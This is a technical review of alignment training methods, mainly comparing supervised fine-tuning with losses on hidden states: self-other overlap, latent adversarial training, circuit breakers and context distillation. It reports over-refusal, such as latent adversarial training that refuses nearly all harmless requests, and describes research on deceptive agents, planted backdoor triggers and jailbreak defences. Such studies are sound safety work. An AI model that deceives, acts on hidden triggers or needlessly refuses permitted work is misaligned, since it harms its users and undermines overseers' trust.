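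Still, the developers are right that their updates differ from those of SFT, which always has a target response, but this establishes only the first of the four senses of difference. A surprising result from an unusual loss doesn't show that SFT on honest answers would generalise any worse, and there is reason not to assume it would. Training on Li, Phuong and Tan's 770 short examples of admitting mistakes was enough to make GPT-4.1 confess to secret objectives in long tasks.

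Neither version of the paper includes an SFT baseline, and no later baseline or independent replication appears to exist. Responses to the unfinished training prompts would contain little of interest, so for an output-matched control, researchers could instead fine-tune a fresh model on the trained model's answers in the burglar scenario and compare the two models on the treasure hunt and the escape room. The fresh model would have an advantage from training on complete scenarios, so it would be impressive if self-other overlap still did better.

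A more basic weakness of the tests is that the honest answer is the room mentioned second in every scenario template that Carauleanu and colleagues list. The second room is also the correct answer in their check that the model can still tell itself from Bob. In that check, the model and Bob have seen the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model must say where Bob thinks it is. Gemma and CalmeRys had to answer with only a room name. Unless the researchers shuffled the order, which they do not report doing, a model that had merely learned to name the second room would have scored perfectly on every test.

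That can't fully explain Mistral's results, because it kept naming the first room in the treasure hunt. But its explanations don't read like a decision to be honest either. In one example, it correctly sends Bob to the dining room for an espresso machine, then adds that the plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others. Swapping the rooms or having Bob ask for the cheap item would be an easy way to find out what the models had learned.

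A second experiment, with small networks that move around a simulated plane, shows the mechanism more clearly. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent, which doesn't know, follows the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the fake landmark. They then kept that reward while fine-tuning the blue agent to have the same activations whether or not the red agent was in view, and penalized it for moving differently from before. Afterwards it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

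Here the loss can be interpreted as training the blue agent to ignore the red agent following it. The blue agent then can't deliberately trap the red one, but it also can't deliberately help it. A loss on outputs could train this directly, by making the blue agent move the same way whether or not the red agent is in view.

All the evidence that self-other overlap changes a model's internals and behaviour comes from comparisons with the untrained model, not with SFT. The researchers did not test whether these changes are durable.

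### Holding activations in place during a new task

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model that learns to give harmful medical advice may also begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A developer can try to prevent this with a small set of well-behaved conversations, here called the alignment data. *Selective Generalization* compares several ways of using them, three of which bear directly on the difference between SFT and a loss on hidden states:

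- Add them as SFT examples: L = L(SFT, task) + λ · L(SFT, alignment data)
- Penalise changes in the model's outputs on them: L = L(SFT, task) + β · KL(p(θ) ‖ p(θ₀))
- Penalise changes in its activations on them: L = L(SFT, task) + β · average over layers of ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

As before, θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. Raising λ or β preserves more of the model's original behaviour, but the model usually learns less of the task, so each method gives a curve of trade-offs rather than a single score.

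The first setup trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 conversations as alignment data. The goal was a model that gives bad advice on medical questions and behaves well on everything else, which is artificial but easy to measure. Mixing in the alignment data slightly reduced good behaviour outside medicine, and giving that data more weight helped but reduced performance on the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO, which trained on pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, gave the two best trade-offs. The penalty on activations did less well. Another group, using the same medical data, also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing.

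The second setup is closer to a mistake a developer might make. A small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some training conversations, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at mathematics, including remainder problems that were not in the data, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. In the alignment data, the assistant corrects a user about a capital city in each conversation.

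Both penalties looked promising this time, but the method with the best position on the plot changes only the direction of each training step, not the target outputs or activations. It removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the gradient of the alignment loss. If the task gradient is (3, 4) and the alignment gradient is (1, 0), the model moves along (0, 4), which to a first approximation leaves the alignment loss unchanged. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only six runs and the confidence intervals were wide.

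Both penalties did better than plain mixing, but a likely reason is the source of the alignment data, which has little to do with hidden states. The responses in the medical setup came from other sources, and some of the responses were not especially well aligned. If the original model gives the next token of such a response a probability of 0.3, SFT pushes that token's logit up by 0.7 from the first step, even if the model would have written something better. The two penalties start at zero and push only once the model has begun to drift, so they preserve the model's own behaviour instead of training it to imitate these responses.

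The comparison lacks a baseline of SFT on responses sampled from the original model. On average, that training minimises KL(p(θ₀) ‖ p(θ)), so it differs from the KL penalty mainly in the order of the two distributions and in the noise from sampling. The researchers agree that rerunning the comparison with this baseline would be valuable. Until someone does, the result shows only that a penalty can generalise better than SFT on one weak dataset.

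The choice of alignment data also mattered a good deal within SFT. A larger and more varied set of safety conversations worked better in the mix than the original 300. In the mathematics setup, the model stopped confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when it was trained on corrections about them.

A toy experiment shows the same pattern more clearly. The researchers taught a Gemma model a rule that assigned a colour to each combination of a point and a word, then reversed the rule for words such as "happy" and "joyful". Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category generally restored little accuracy beyond that word, although one random string of characters restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Adding examples with five words from one category often improved accuracy on other categories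 too. Words for negative emotions, however, improved accuracy only slowly on other words of that kind and rarely on anything else.

Comparing the output penalty with the hidden-state penalty is more useful for judging losses on hidden states, because both use the same text and measure change from the original model. The output penalty did better in the medical setup, and there was no clear difference between the two in the mathematics setup. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, found that matching activations held up better when training prompts were scarce. But their model had to learn to treat odd spellings of a prompt like normal ones, whereas these models had to keep their behaviour on some prompts and change it on others. Penalising every layer equally may be a poor fit for that, since it also discourages harmless internal changes that the new task needs.

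In terms of the four senses, the updates differ by construction, and behaviour on untrained prompts differed from that of plain mixing. The researchers did not compare the finished models' internals. The experiments also don't show whether the model's alignment would last if a later developer trained it without the penalties, because the penalties were active throughout the fine-tuning that threatened that alignment.

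A penalty on all change can also look good for the wrong reason. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that when the desired skill is narrow, such as giving bad medical advice, a method benefits from suppressing every kind of generalisation. This criticism applies to the medical setup, but less to the mathematics setup because it also measured whether the new skill carried over to other problems.

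Riché and colleagues therefore tested nine setups in which the model should generalise one trait and not another. In one, the model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and was supposed to learn to answer in French everywhere without becoming misaligned. The KL penalty, which they applied to ordinary conversations, did worst overall of four existing methods, even when they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each setup. The confidence intervals were again wide. But a poor result is unsurprising, because the penalty discourages large changes in output probabilities, and answering ordinary questions in French requires them. They did not test a penalty on activations, but it would probably have the same problem, since a model can hardly switch languages without changing its hidden states.

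## Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's activations and trains it to produce an ordinary target output, such as a refusal, despite the change. Circuit breakers instead train the activations directly and give the model no target output for harmful text. Researchers have used both mainly to protect models against jailbreaks.

### One step of LAT

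Split a model at some layer. The lower part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the upper part, g, turns those into output probabilities. LAT solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find a perturbation δ to the activations, with norm at most ε, that makes the desired response y as unlikely as possible. The outer problem is to train the weights θ to make y likely despite δ. With ε = 0 this is SFT on the same responses, so anything LAT adds must come from training with perturbed activations.

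A training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of prompts up to the chosen layers.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss responds to each entry of δ, and move δ to raise the loss. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, repeat this 16 times.
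3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to make the right response more likely. Merzouk and colleagues make four such updates.
4. In most versions, also train on harmless prompts without a perturbation, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

For a small example, suppose a harmful prompt produces two hidden numbers, h = (2, 1), and the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = w · h and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then m is 2 and the model refuses 88% of the time. If ε is 3, the worst perturbation points straight against w. It is (−1.8, −2.4), which moves h to (0.2, −1.4) and lowers the chance of refusal to 27%. The push at the output is 0.12 in SFT and 0.73 in LAT. One update of w with a step size of 0.5 gives:

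| | Refusal, no perturbation | Refusal, worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 27% |
| After one SFT step | 91% | 26% |
| After one LAT step | 84% | 36% |

SFT raised both weights, which made refusal more likely but also more sensitive to perturbations. LAT cut the second weight from 0.80 to 0.29, which somewhat lowered the probability of refusal on the unperturbed prompt but made it harder for perturbations to change the model's response.

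The search matters because a random perturbation of the same length would do very little. In Llama 2 7B, typically only about 1/64 of its length would lie along any given direction. Other methods can find a damaging direction with less compute, though. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, remove a direction associated with refusal from the activations. They found that this removal approximates the worst perturbation.

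### Results against training without the perturbation

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted to fix failures that developers had not found. They argued that searching directly for an internal state may be easier than finding the rare prompt that would cause it. But the search can also reach states that no prompt would cause.

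In one experiment, they planted backdoors (keywords that make the model write a fixed string of nonsense) in Llama 2 7B. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 good responses that contained none of the keywords. They compared LAT with random perturbations of the same size and with adversarial training on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than embedding-space training on one dataset and less effectively on another, although the backdoors were the same. Under some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger. The random perturbations are a useful control, but none of the three methods is plain SFT, because each one perturbs something.

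Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, came closer to the comparison with SFT. Their search aims at a particular failure. For each harmful request they had a refusal c and a harmful response r, and the two steps were

inner: choose δ to minimise −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

outer: choose θ to minimise −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)) + loss on harmless prompts

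with both probabilities in each line computed from the perturbed activations. Without the perturbation, the outer step is what they call refusal training. It contains the SFT loss on c and a second term that makes r less likely. On Llama 3 8B, the averages over five kinds of jailbreak were:

| Training | Attacks that succeed | General knowledge (MMLU) | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 63.8% | 0 |
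| Refusal training | 7.2% | 63.9% | 1 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 2.2% | 61.3% | 9 |

Refusal training alone achieved about three quarters of the reduction. The perturbations removed more than two thirds of what was left, but used nine times the compute and lowered the knowledge score by 2.6 points. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the latent perturbations from that of the embedding ones. On Llama 2, where the researchers tested embedding perturbations alone, those lowered the average to about 2%, so LAT had little left to improve.

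SFT adds little here because the original Llama 2 already refused every plain harmful request in the test, so training on those refusals leaves almost no error to correct. Yet the five attacks still succeeded 18% of the time. LAT creates errors to correct by perturbing the activations, but a developer can also create them with text, by training on refusals to disguised requests, as in BCT. Sheshadri and colleagues included a method that searches for hostile text during training, and LAT matched or beat it on all but one measure with about 1/700 of the compute. As a baseline, a fixed set of disguised requests would have needed far less compute than that search.

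Their backdoor experiment is stronger evidence. They took five models that behave harmfully when a prompt contains a secret trigger and trained them with DPO, with and without LAT, on data that lacked the trigger. They then used a model that rates safety to score responses to prompts containing the trigger. One backdoored model scored −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Another scored −4.3 after DPO and 0.0 after DPO with LAT. The DPO runs are an exact control with LAT strength set to zero, since they used the same pairs, loss and number of steps. The trigger was also out-of-distribution.

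They also tried improving the data by adding approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. On the first of those models, this raised the score after plain DPO only to −4.2. So in this case, plain DPO didn't match LAT with either the original or the improved data. These results are for DPO, not SFT. SFT on examples with the exact trigger might well have worked, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write those examples.

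It is less clear how well LAT's effects survive further training. After using various methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained it on two examples of the removed text, up to 20 times. On average, this closed 75% of the gap to the original model when LAT had not been used and 60% when it had. But LAT had usually removed more knowledge to begin with. In one comparison on biology questions, accuracy rose from 37% to 63% without LAT and from 27% to 55% with it. The LAT model finished lower but regained slightly more points. The other model may have had no more to regain, since it was back at the original's level.

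### Sixty-six statements

If LAT works by maintaining a training error after SFT would have stopped learning, it might need very little data. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Personality Alignment* with 66 statements adapted from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions a harmful request. For example, a model learns to disagree with "I insult people" while the perturbation pushes it to agree.

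Merzouk and colleagues developed the method further and trained mainly on undesirable statements, so every target response was "I do not agree with this statement." On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to nearly zero within 30 steps. With SFT, the model would probably learn to write this one sentence within a few steps, leaving almost nothing to correct, whereas LAT can keep finding states in which the model would agree.

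That is a prediction, because neither paper reports SFT on the same statements. The closest evidence is a test of different perturbation sizes (ε), in which attack success fell steadily as ε grew, with much smaller reductions beyond ε = 1. This suggests that the perturbation accounts for much of the effect. A run at ε = 0 would have taken minutes on a single GPU.

It is less clear whether the content of the statements matters. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed the answers, shuffled them or used statements about traits such as artistic interest, attack success could still fall to a low level, but the models lost far more general ability in the process. Some of LAT's protection may therefore come from damage that makes a model worse at everything, including harmful tasks. Le and colleagues had found that training on reversed answers made Llama 3 more vulnerable to most attacks than no training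 at all. Longer training might explain the disagreement.

The same two papers suggest that standard LAT makes models refuse too many harmless requests. Merzouk and colleagues gave the models 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the model trained on personality statements 66%, and the model trained with LAT on harmful requests 99%. For Llama 3, Le and colleagues reported refusal rates of 99.6% after standard LAT and 97.3% after their own method. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their LAT version of Llama 3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but those requests resembled harmful ones only in style and were probably a much easier test. Comparing LAT with refusal training at equal rates of needless refusal could give quite different results from the table above.

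### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the observation that a model which has been tricked into beginning a harmful answer usually carries on. They wanted to interrupt it, whatever the trick. Let h₀ be the original model's activations on some text and h the activations of the model in training. The loss has two parts:

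- on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))
- on ordinary text: ‖h − h₀‖

If h₀ is (3, 4), the first part is 1 when h is also (3, 4), 0.96 at (4, 3), and 0 at both (4, −3) and (−3, −4), because negative cosines count as 0. The first part therefore doesn't penalize any h that is at least 90° from h₀. The second part resembles ACT, except that both sets of activations come from the same prompt. During training, the weight on the first part halves while the weight on the second rises from zero to match it.

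This loss includes no target for what the model should write after harmful text. The upper layers receive unfamiliar activations, and the model may refuse or produce nonsense. To measure needless refusals, Zou and colleagues had to look for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases.

Circuit breakers have no target, but the same is true of some losses on outputs, such as the term −log(1 − p) in refusal training, which has no target text. Suppose the harmful next token has probability 0.5 and two others have 0.3 and 0.2. The gradients at the three logits are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so by the formula q = p − g the implied target is 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This is the model's own distribution with the harmful token removed and the rest scaled up. However, this loss acts only on the exact tokens in the training text, so a model could learn to avoid them and give the same instructions in other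 words. Changing the activations, as circuit breakers do, might prevent that if the same activations produce both wordings.

Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. General ability hardly changed, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later concluded that some of the robustness claims may be overstated.

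The baselines were the two models as their developers released them, and a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one type of attack. Zou and colleagues did not fine-tune either starting model on refusals to their own harmful requests, so their results don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the additional safety data. A fair SFT baseline should train on responses that begin badly and then stop, as well as on refusals from the start. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model which always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it cannot recover once a harmful answer is under way. SFT can teach this recovery in at least some cases. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, BCT eliminated the extra compliance that an attacker's opening words had caused in Llama 3.1 8B.

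Two of Zou and colleagues' tests make the method look less distinctive. In one, they trained a small classifier on the original model's activations and had it replace the response with a refusal whenever it detected harm. Averaged over five conditions, this lowered attack success on Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attackers did not try to fool the classifier, so 14.3% may be too low, but the original model's activations evidently already contained most of the information needed to detect harm. In the other test, they trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time. Protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training data, so a loss on activations still needs well-chosen examples.

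### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined the internals of three versions of Llama 2 7B. One was the chat model as Meta released it. It represents ordinary safety SFT here, although Meta had also trained it with reinforcement learning. The other two were trained further, one with perturbations to the embeddings and the other with perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4.

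The researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations for each harmless instruction from those for its harmful partner. They analysed the differences by singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then the best direction at a right angle to it, and so on. If σᵢ is the strength of the i-th direction, its share is σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ². The shares were:

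| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model as released | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding perturbations | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but it did the opposite. They describe the new representation as more concentrated and easier to approximate with a single vector. It is more concentrated, but most of the change is in the second direction, whose share quadrupled while the first direction's grew by only five points. The LAT model's differences lie closer to a plane than the other models' do, but that alone does not make them easier to approximate with a single vector.

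This concentration did not consistently improve safety, since the LAT model was more robust than the chat model in some tests and less robust in others.

The gap between LAT and the chat model could come partly from additional fine-tuning, which the chat model did not have. The model with embedding perturbations is a better control because it also had further training. Its representation did not become more concentrated, so the layer at which the perturbation enters probably matters. A run with no perturbation would have shown whether LAT differs from SFT in this respect. The comparison also used only one model of each kind, and the paired instructions differed in more than harm. One pair contrasted a request for a hacking script with a request for health tips, so some of the variation may reflect topic instead of refusal.

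### Comparisons on equal terms

More recent work makes fairer comparisons but does not quite address this question. *HARC* (2026) retrains circuit breakers and a related method on the same two models and tests them with the same software as its own method, so methods that act on activations are compared under the same conditions. *MixAT* (2025) compares several forms of adversarial training on robustness, general ability and cost.

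*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrains circuit breakers because the released models had been trained on the test it uses to measure needless refusals. It also trains models with SFT and reports that more compute did not improve their balance between safety and needless refusal. This makes it less likely that Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training would have matched LAT with nine times the compute, although they used different models and data.

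*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) is a good template. It trains three base models with SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and ORPO, using matched settings, and the two kinds of SFT share the same 20,000 prompts. The design could easily include LAT as a fourth condition, LAT with ε = 0 as a fifth, and SFT on disguised requests as a sixth.

An output-matched control would be harder to set up for LAT than for most methods. On plain harmful requests, the LAT model's refusals would look much like the original model's, so SFT on them would teach a copy of the original model very little. The sampled prompts would have to include some jailbreaks, with others held back for the test. For circuit breakers, the copy would sometimes have to be trained on nonsense outputs. It might learn to write nonsense only after the kinds of attack in its training data, while circuit breakers interrupt harmful text however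 it begins. That would be a real difference in generalisation, and it would be fairly easy to test for.

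## Context distillation: training a model to act as if prompted

Writing an instruction is often the quickest way to change how a model behaves. A developer can put a safety policy in the system prompt, and the model will mostly follow it. But the policy takes up context in every conversation and has no effect if someone leaves it out. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the policy were in the prompt, even when it isn't.

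In context distillation, a teacher model has extra context in its prompt, such as a policy, a few worked examples or a long document. A student model learns to respond as the teacher does, but without that context. The two usually start as copies of the same model, so at first only their prompts differ. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common losses: the SFT loss on responses sampled from the teacher, and the KL divergence from the teacher's full next-token probabilities to the student's. On average, both losses push the student in the same direction.

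### Sampling from the teacher is SFT

For a prompt x and a context c, let T(y) be the probability that the teacher, which sees both, writes the response y. Let S(y) be the probability that the student writes y after seeing only x. If a developer fine-tunes the student on responses sampled from the teacher, the expected SFT loss is

−Σ T(y) log S(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Since log S(y) = log T(y) − log(T(y)/S(y)), this equals

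Σ T(y) log(T(y)/S(y)) − Σ T(y) log T(y) = KL(T‖S) + H(T)

H(T) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. As long as the teacher's weights stay fixed, H(T) is constant, so the two losses have the same expected gradient. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) states this equivalence. For a response written by a person, the target at each step has zero entropy, so the SFT loss equals the KL divergence, as *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out.

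Context distillation on sampled responses is therefore SFT on chosen outputs. The context affects what the responses contain, but once the developer has saved them, training proceeds as in any other SFT run. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, sampled honeypot responses with extra instructions and removed the instructions before training. The derivation doesn't depend on why the teacher and student differ, so it also covers a teacher steered by a vector.

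Suppose the teacher refuses a certain kind of request 70% of the time and the student refuses it 20% of the time. If we treat the response as a single choice between refusing and answering, the expected SFT loss is 1.19, the sum of a KL divergence of 0.58 and an entropy of 0.61. Training on the teacher's full probabilities gives a gradient of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 at the logit for refusing. Training on sampled responses gives −0.8 in 70% of cases and 0.2 in the other 30%, which also averages −0.5. Sampling adds noise, but both methods move the student toward a refusal rate of 70%.

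If a teacher following a safety policy refuses a request 70% of the time and the developer keeps only its most likely answer, every training response is a refusal and the student learns to refuse 100% of the time. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) used this shortcut for machine translation, where one good sentence is usually enough. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar but milder effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the refusal rate in the training data from 70% to 84%.

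### Where context distillation can depart from SFT

Full token probabilities give the student more information per response. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) argued in *Learning by Distilling Context* that training on one sampled token at each position wastes information and makes the gradients noisy, so they drew 100 tokens at each position. The extra information matters most when prompts are scarce, and its advantage disappears with enough samples.

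Reversing the KL divergence changes the target whenever the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the policy makes the teacher refuse one kind of request 99% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, and the student, without the policy, can't tell the two apart. If both kinds are equally common, KL(T‖S) is lowest when the student refuses 64.5% of the time, the average of the two rates. KL(S‖T) is lowest when the student's log-odds of refusing are the average of the teacher's, which gives a refusal rate of 87%. KL(S‖T) gives more weight to the cases where the teacher is nearly certain.

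Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the forward direction leaves the student's outputs more varied than the teacher's. The reverse direction makes them less varied, until the gap between student and teacher gets too large. Adding context to a prompt also usually makes a model's outputs less varied, and they found that the best training settings compensated for this.

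The developer can also train on text that the student writes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) relates this choice to the direction of the KL divergence. Summing the forward divergence over the tokens of the teacher's responses gives, on average, KL(T‖S) for whole responses, and summing the reverse divergence over the tokens of the student's responses gives KL(S‖T). The other two pairings generally give neither. Researchers therefore tend to change the source of the text and the direction of the divergence together, which makes it hard to tell which change made a difference.

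The remaining option is a loss on activations, which trains the student to process a prompt as the teacher does rather than only write the same response.

### The first experiments

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "context distillation" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They trained a student model without the prompt to match the predictions of the original model with the prompt, the teacher. The loss was KL(T‖S), where T is the teacher's predicted distribution and S is the student's. The training text came from a large general corpus, not from the teacher, so the original method was not supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses.

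"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" compares context distillation with fine-tuning on the prompt itself, and illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new text. Context distillation worked about as well as prompting on many of the paper's tests, although human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Its advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when both models were given a short prompt after training.

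Snell and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's own responses, which is now the usual version of context distillation. In one experiment, the teacher saw a few examples of how to turn English questions into database queries. The student saw no examples and learned from the teacher's answers to new questions that the model had also written. With four examples, the student got 22.1% of test queries right, compared with 13.4% for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. With eight, the scores were 27.9% and 18.9%.

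The student's gain comes from more data, not from a new kind of training. Snell and colleagues present it as evidence that context distillation can beat learning by gradient descent, but the student also learned by gradient descent. It trained on many teacher-written answers, while the baseline trained on four or eight examples. The result does show that a model can use a few examples to write a larger SFT dataset, which is useful.

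### Matching the activations that examples produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, argue that copying a prompted model's responses doesn't make another model work like it inside. Their method has two stages. They first run the model with examples in its prompt, save the outputs of every attention layer while it writes a response, and train a copy without the examples to produce the same vectors:

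L = Σ ‖A(without examples) − A(with examples)‖²

The second stage is ordinary SFT on the correct answers. The context for each training question is the other training examples, which keeps the data equal. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over five sets of four examples. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, which measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 65% of the time, its error is 0.25.

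| Task | Examples in the prompt | SFT alone | Activation matching, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4% (0.13) | 65.2% (0.22) | 90.4% (0.06) |
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6% (0.12) | 67.4% (0.31) | 78.7% (0.16) |
| True-or-false questions | 66.0% (0.07) | 52.4% (0.29) | 62.4% (0.29) |
| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.3% |

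The advantage carried over to other datasets. Training on film reviews gave 82.4% accuracy on financial news with both stages and 68.4% with SFT alone. On tasks with one-token answers, the two-stage method was significantly more accurate at every training set size up to 128 examples, though the improvement in calibration was not significant at 16 or 32. On tasks with longer answers, it was significantly more accurate with up to 8 examples but not with 16.

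Mishra and colleagues also compared the weight changes. All their models used LoRA with rank 8, so each change to a weight matrix spans at most eight directions. If U₁ and U₂ hold the directions for two models, the overlap is

(1/8) · ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²

which is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are at right angles. Models trained with both stages overlapped by about 39% on average with models that had only the activation stage. Models trained by SFT alone overlapped with neither. The researchers conclude that SFT alone can hardly reach the weights that activation matching finds.

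That conclusion is too strong. The two-stage models began SFT from weights that activation matching had already changed, so some overlap was almost guaranteed. In 2,560 dimensions, two random sets of eight directions overlap by about 0.3%, and two SFT runs with different seeds might not overlap much more. Measuring the overlap between such runs would show whether the near-zero figure is due to the loss or just to the many ways a large model can be fine-tuned.

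For the behavioural claim, the main baseline has another problem. SFT alone learned from the correct answers, while the activation stage learned from what the model does with examples in its prompt. A closer control trains on the prompted model's own responses, and Mishra and colleagues ran this too. The table shows results for small Llama models, where the last row trains on activations and responses at the same time:

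| Method | School mathematics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 34.6% | 77.0% (0.10) |
| SFT on sampled responses | 28.2% | 52.3% (0.38) |
| SFT on full probabilities | 36.1% | 55.9% (0.16) |
| Activations and sampled responses | 37.0% | 66.9% (0.28) |

On mathematics, training on full output probabilities worked nearly as well as matching activations. On film reviews, activation matching was more accurate but less well calibrated, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points over five runs. Activation matching also had an extra setting to tune, with four values to choose from. So when both methods use the same prompted model as the teacher, the case for matching activations is much weaker than it appears from the main results.

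The answer for each film review is one token, so SFT on eight reviews has only eight target tokens, while the activation loss gives a target at every layer. Wolf and colleagues also found that activation matching degraded less when training prompts were scarce. But a developer who has a prompted teacher can usually ask it more questions, as Snell and colleagues did, and the experiment doesn't show whether matching activations would still help with the extra data.

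### Learning from the student's own text

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., February 2026) proposed letting the student write the responses. The student answers without the context, and the teacher, which has the context, computes its own probabilities at every token of that answer. Training minimises KL(S‖T). The paper's baseline is the usual method, which trains on the teacher's responses using the forward divergence, so by the identity above it is close to an SFT control.

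One experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the student and the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a fixed teacher. The task was to decide whether short texts were offensive or hateful, using a safety prompt with instructions to consider tone, context and evidence. The student trained on its own text did better at this task than the baseline. It also kept its original accuracy on unrelated medical questions, where it scored about 4 points higher than the baseline.

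This comparison is out-of-distribution, but it measures forgetting, not whether the safety behaviour spreads to new situations. With 500 medical questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 4-point gap is suggestive at best. Other tests of retention gave mixed results. After training on a grid game called Frozen Lake, the on-policy student scored 2 points higher on following instructions, but after training on Sokoban the gap was 0.1 points. The baseline differed in both the source of the text and the direction of the divergence, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. Studies that change only the sampling are better evidence on that question.

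When teacher and student were the same size, students trained with either method often did better than the prompted model they were trained to imitate. For example, Llama-3.2-3B answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without a medical prompt and 66.4% with one. Without the prompt, it answered 71.0% correctly after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy version. Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and averaged the three checkpoints with the best test accuracy, which inflates both scores. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the methods, because choosing the best checkpoints favours runs that fluctuate more, and they describe the on-policy runs as steadier.

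Accuracy on Sokoban was 53.9% with a fixed teacher but 18.8% when the teacher shared the student's changing weights. A changing teacher also breaks the identity, because H(T) is no longer constant and each update moves the target. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a more worrying risk of such loops in its title.

### A constitution that only the teacher sees

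In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, a March 2026 blog post from the AI company Baseten, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) shortened Anthropic's constitution for Claude and gave it to a fixed copy of Qwen3-4B, which served as the teacher. The student, another copy of the model, was never given the constitution. It answered questions about violence, privacy violations and similar harms, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

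The researchers then tested the trained student on 50 nonsense questions from a benchmark called BullshitBench. One question is how to reorganise code review when nobody changes an AI's code suggestions any more, on the premise that developers accept 64% of them now and that the figure, rising by 8 points a quarter, will soon reach 100%. The student objected to such questions much more often than the original model did and scored about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. It still answered 50 sensible questions, which the researchers had made by rewriting other nonsense ones, so it hadn't just learned to object to everything.

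A version trained on the teacher's responses didn't improve on the original model. Kirkby and O'Neill take this as evidence that the student has to train on text it generates itself. They call the failed version essentially standard distillation, but by their description it was not SFT, because they weighted each of the teacher's tokens by log T − log S, where T and S are the probabilities the teacher and student assign to the token. When the student assigns a token a higher probability than the teacher does, the weight is negative and training lowers the student's probability for that token, whereas SFT would raise it.

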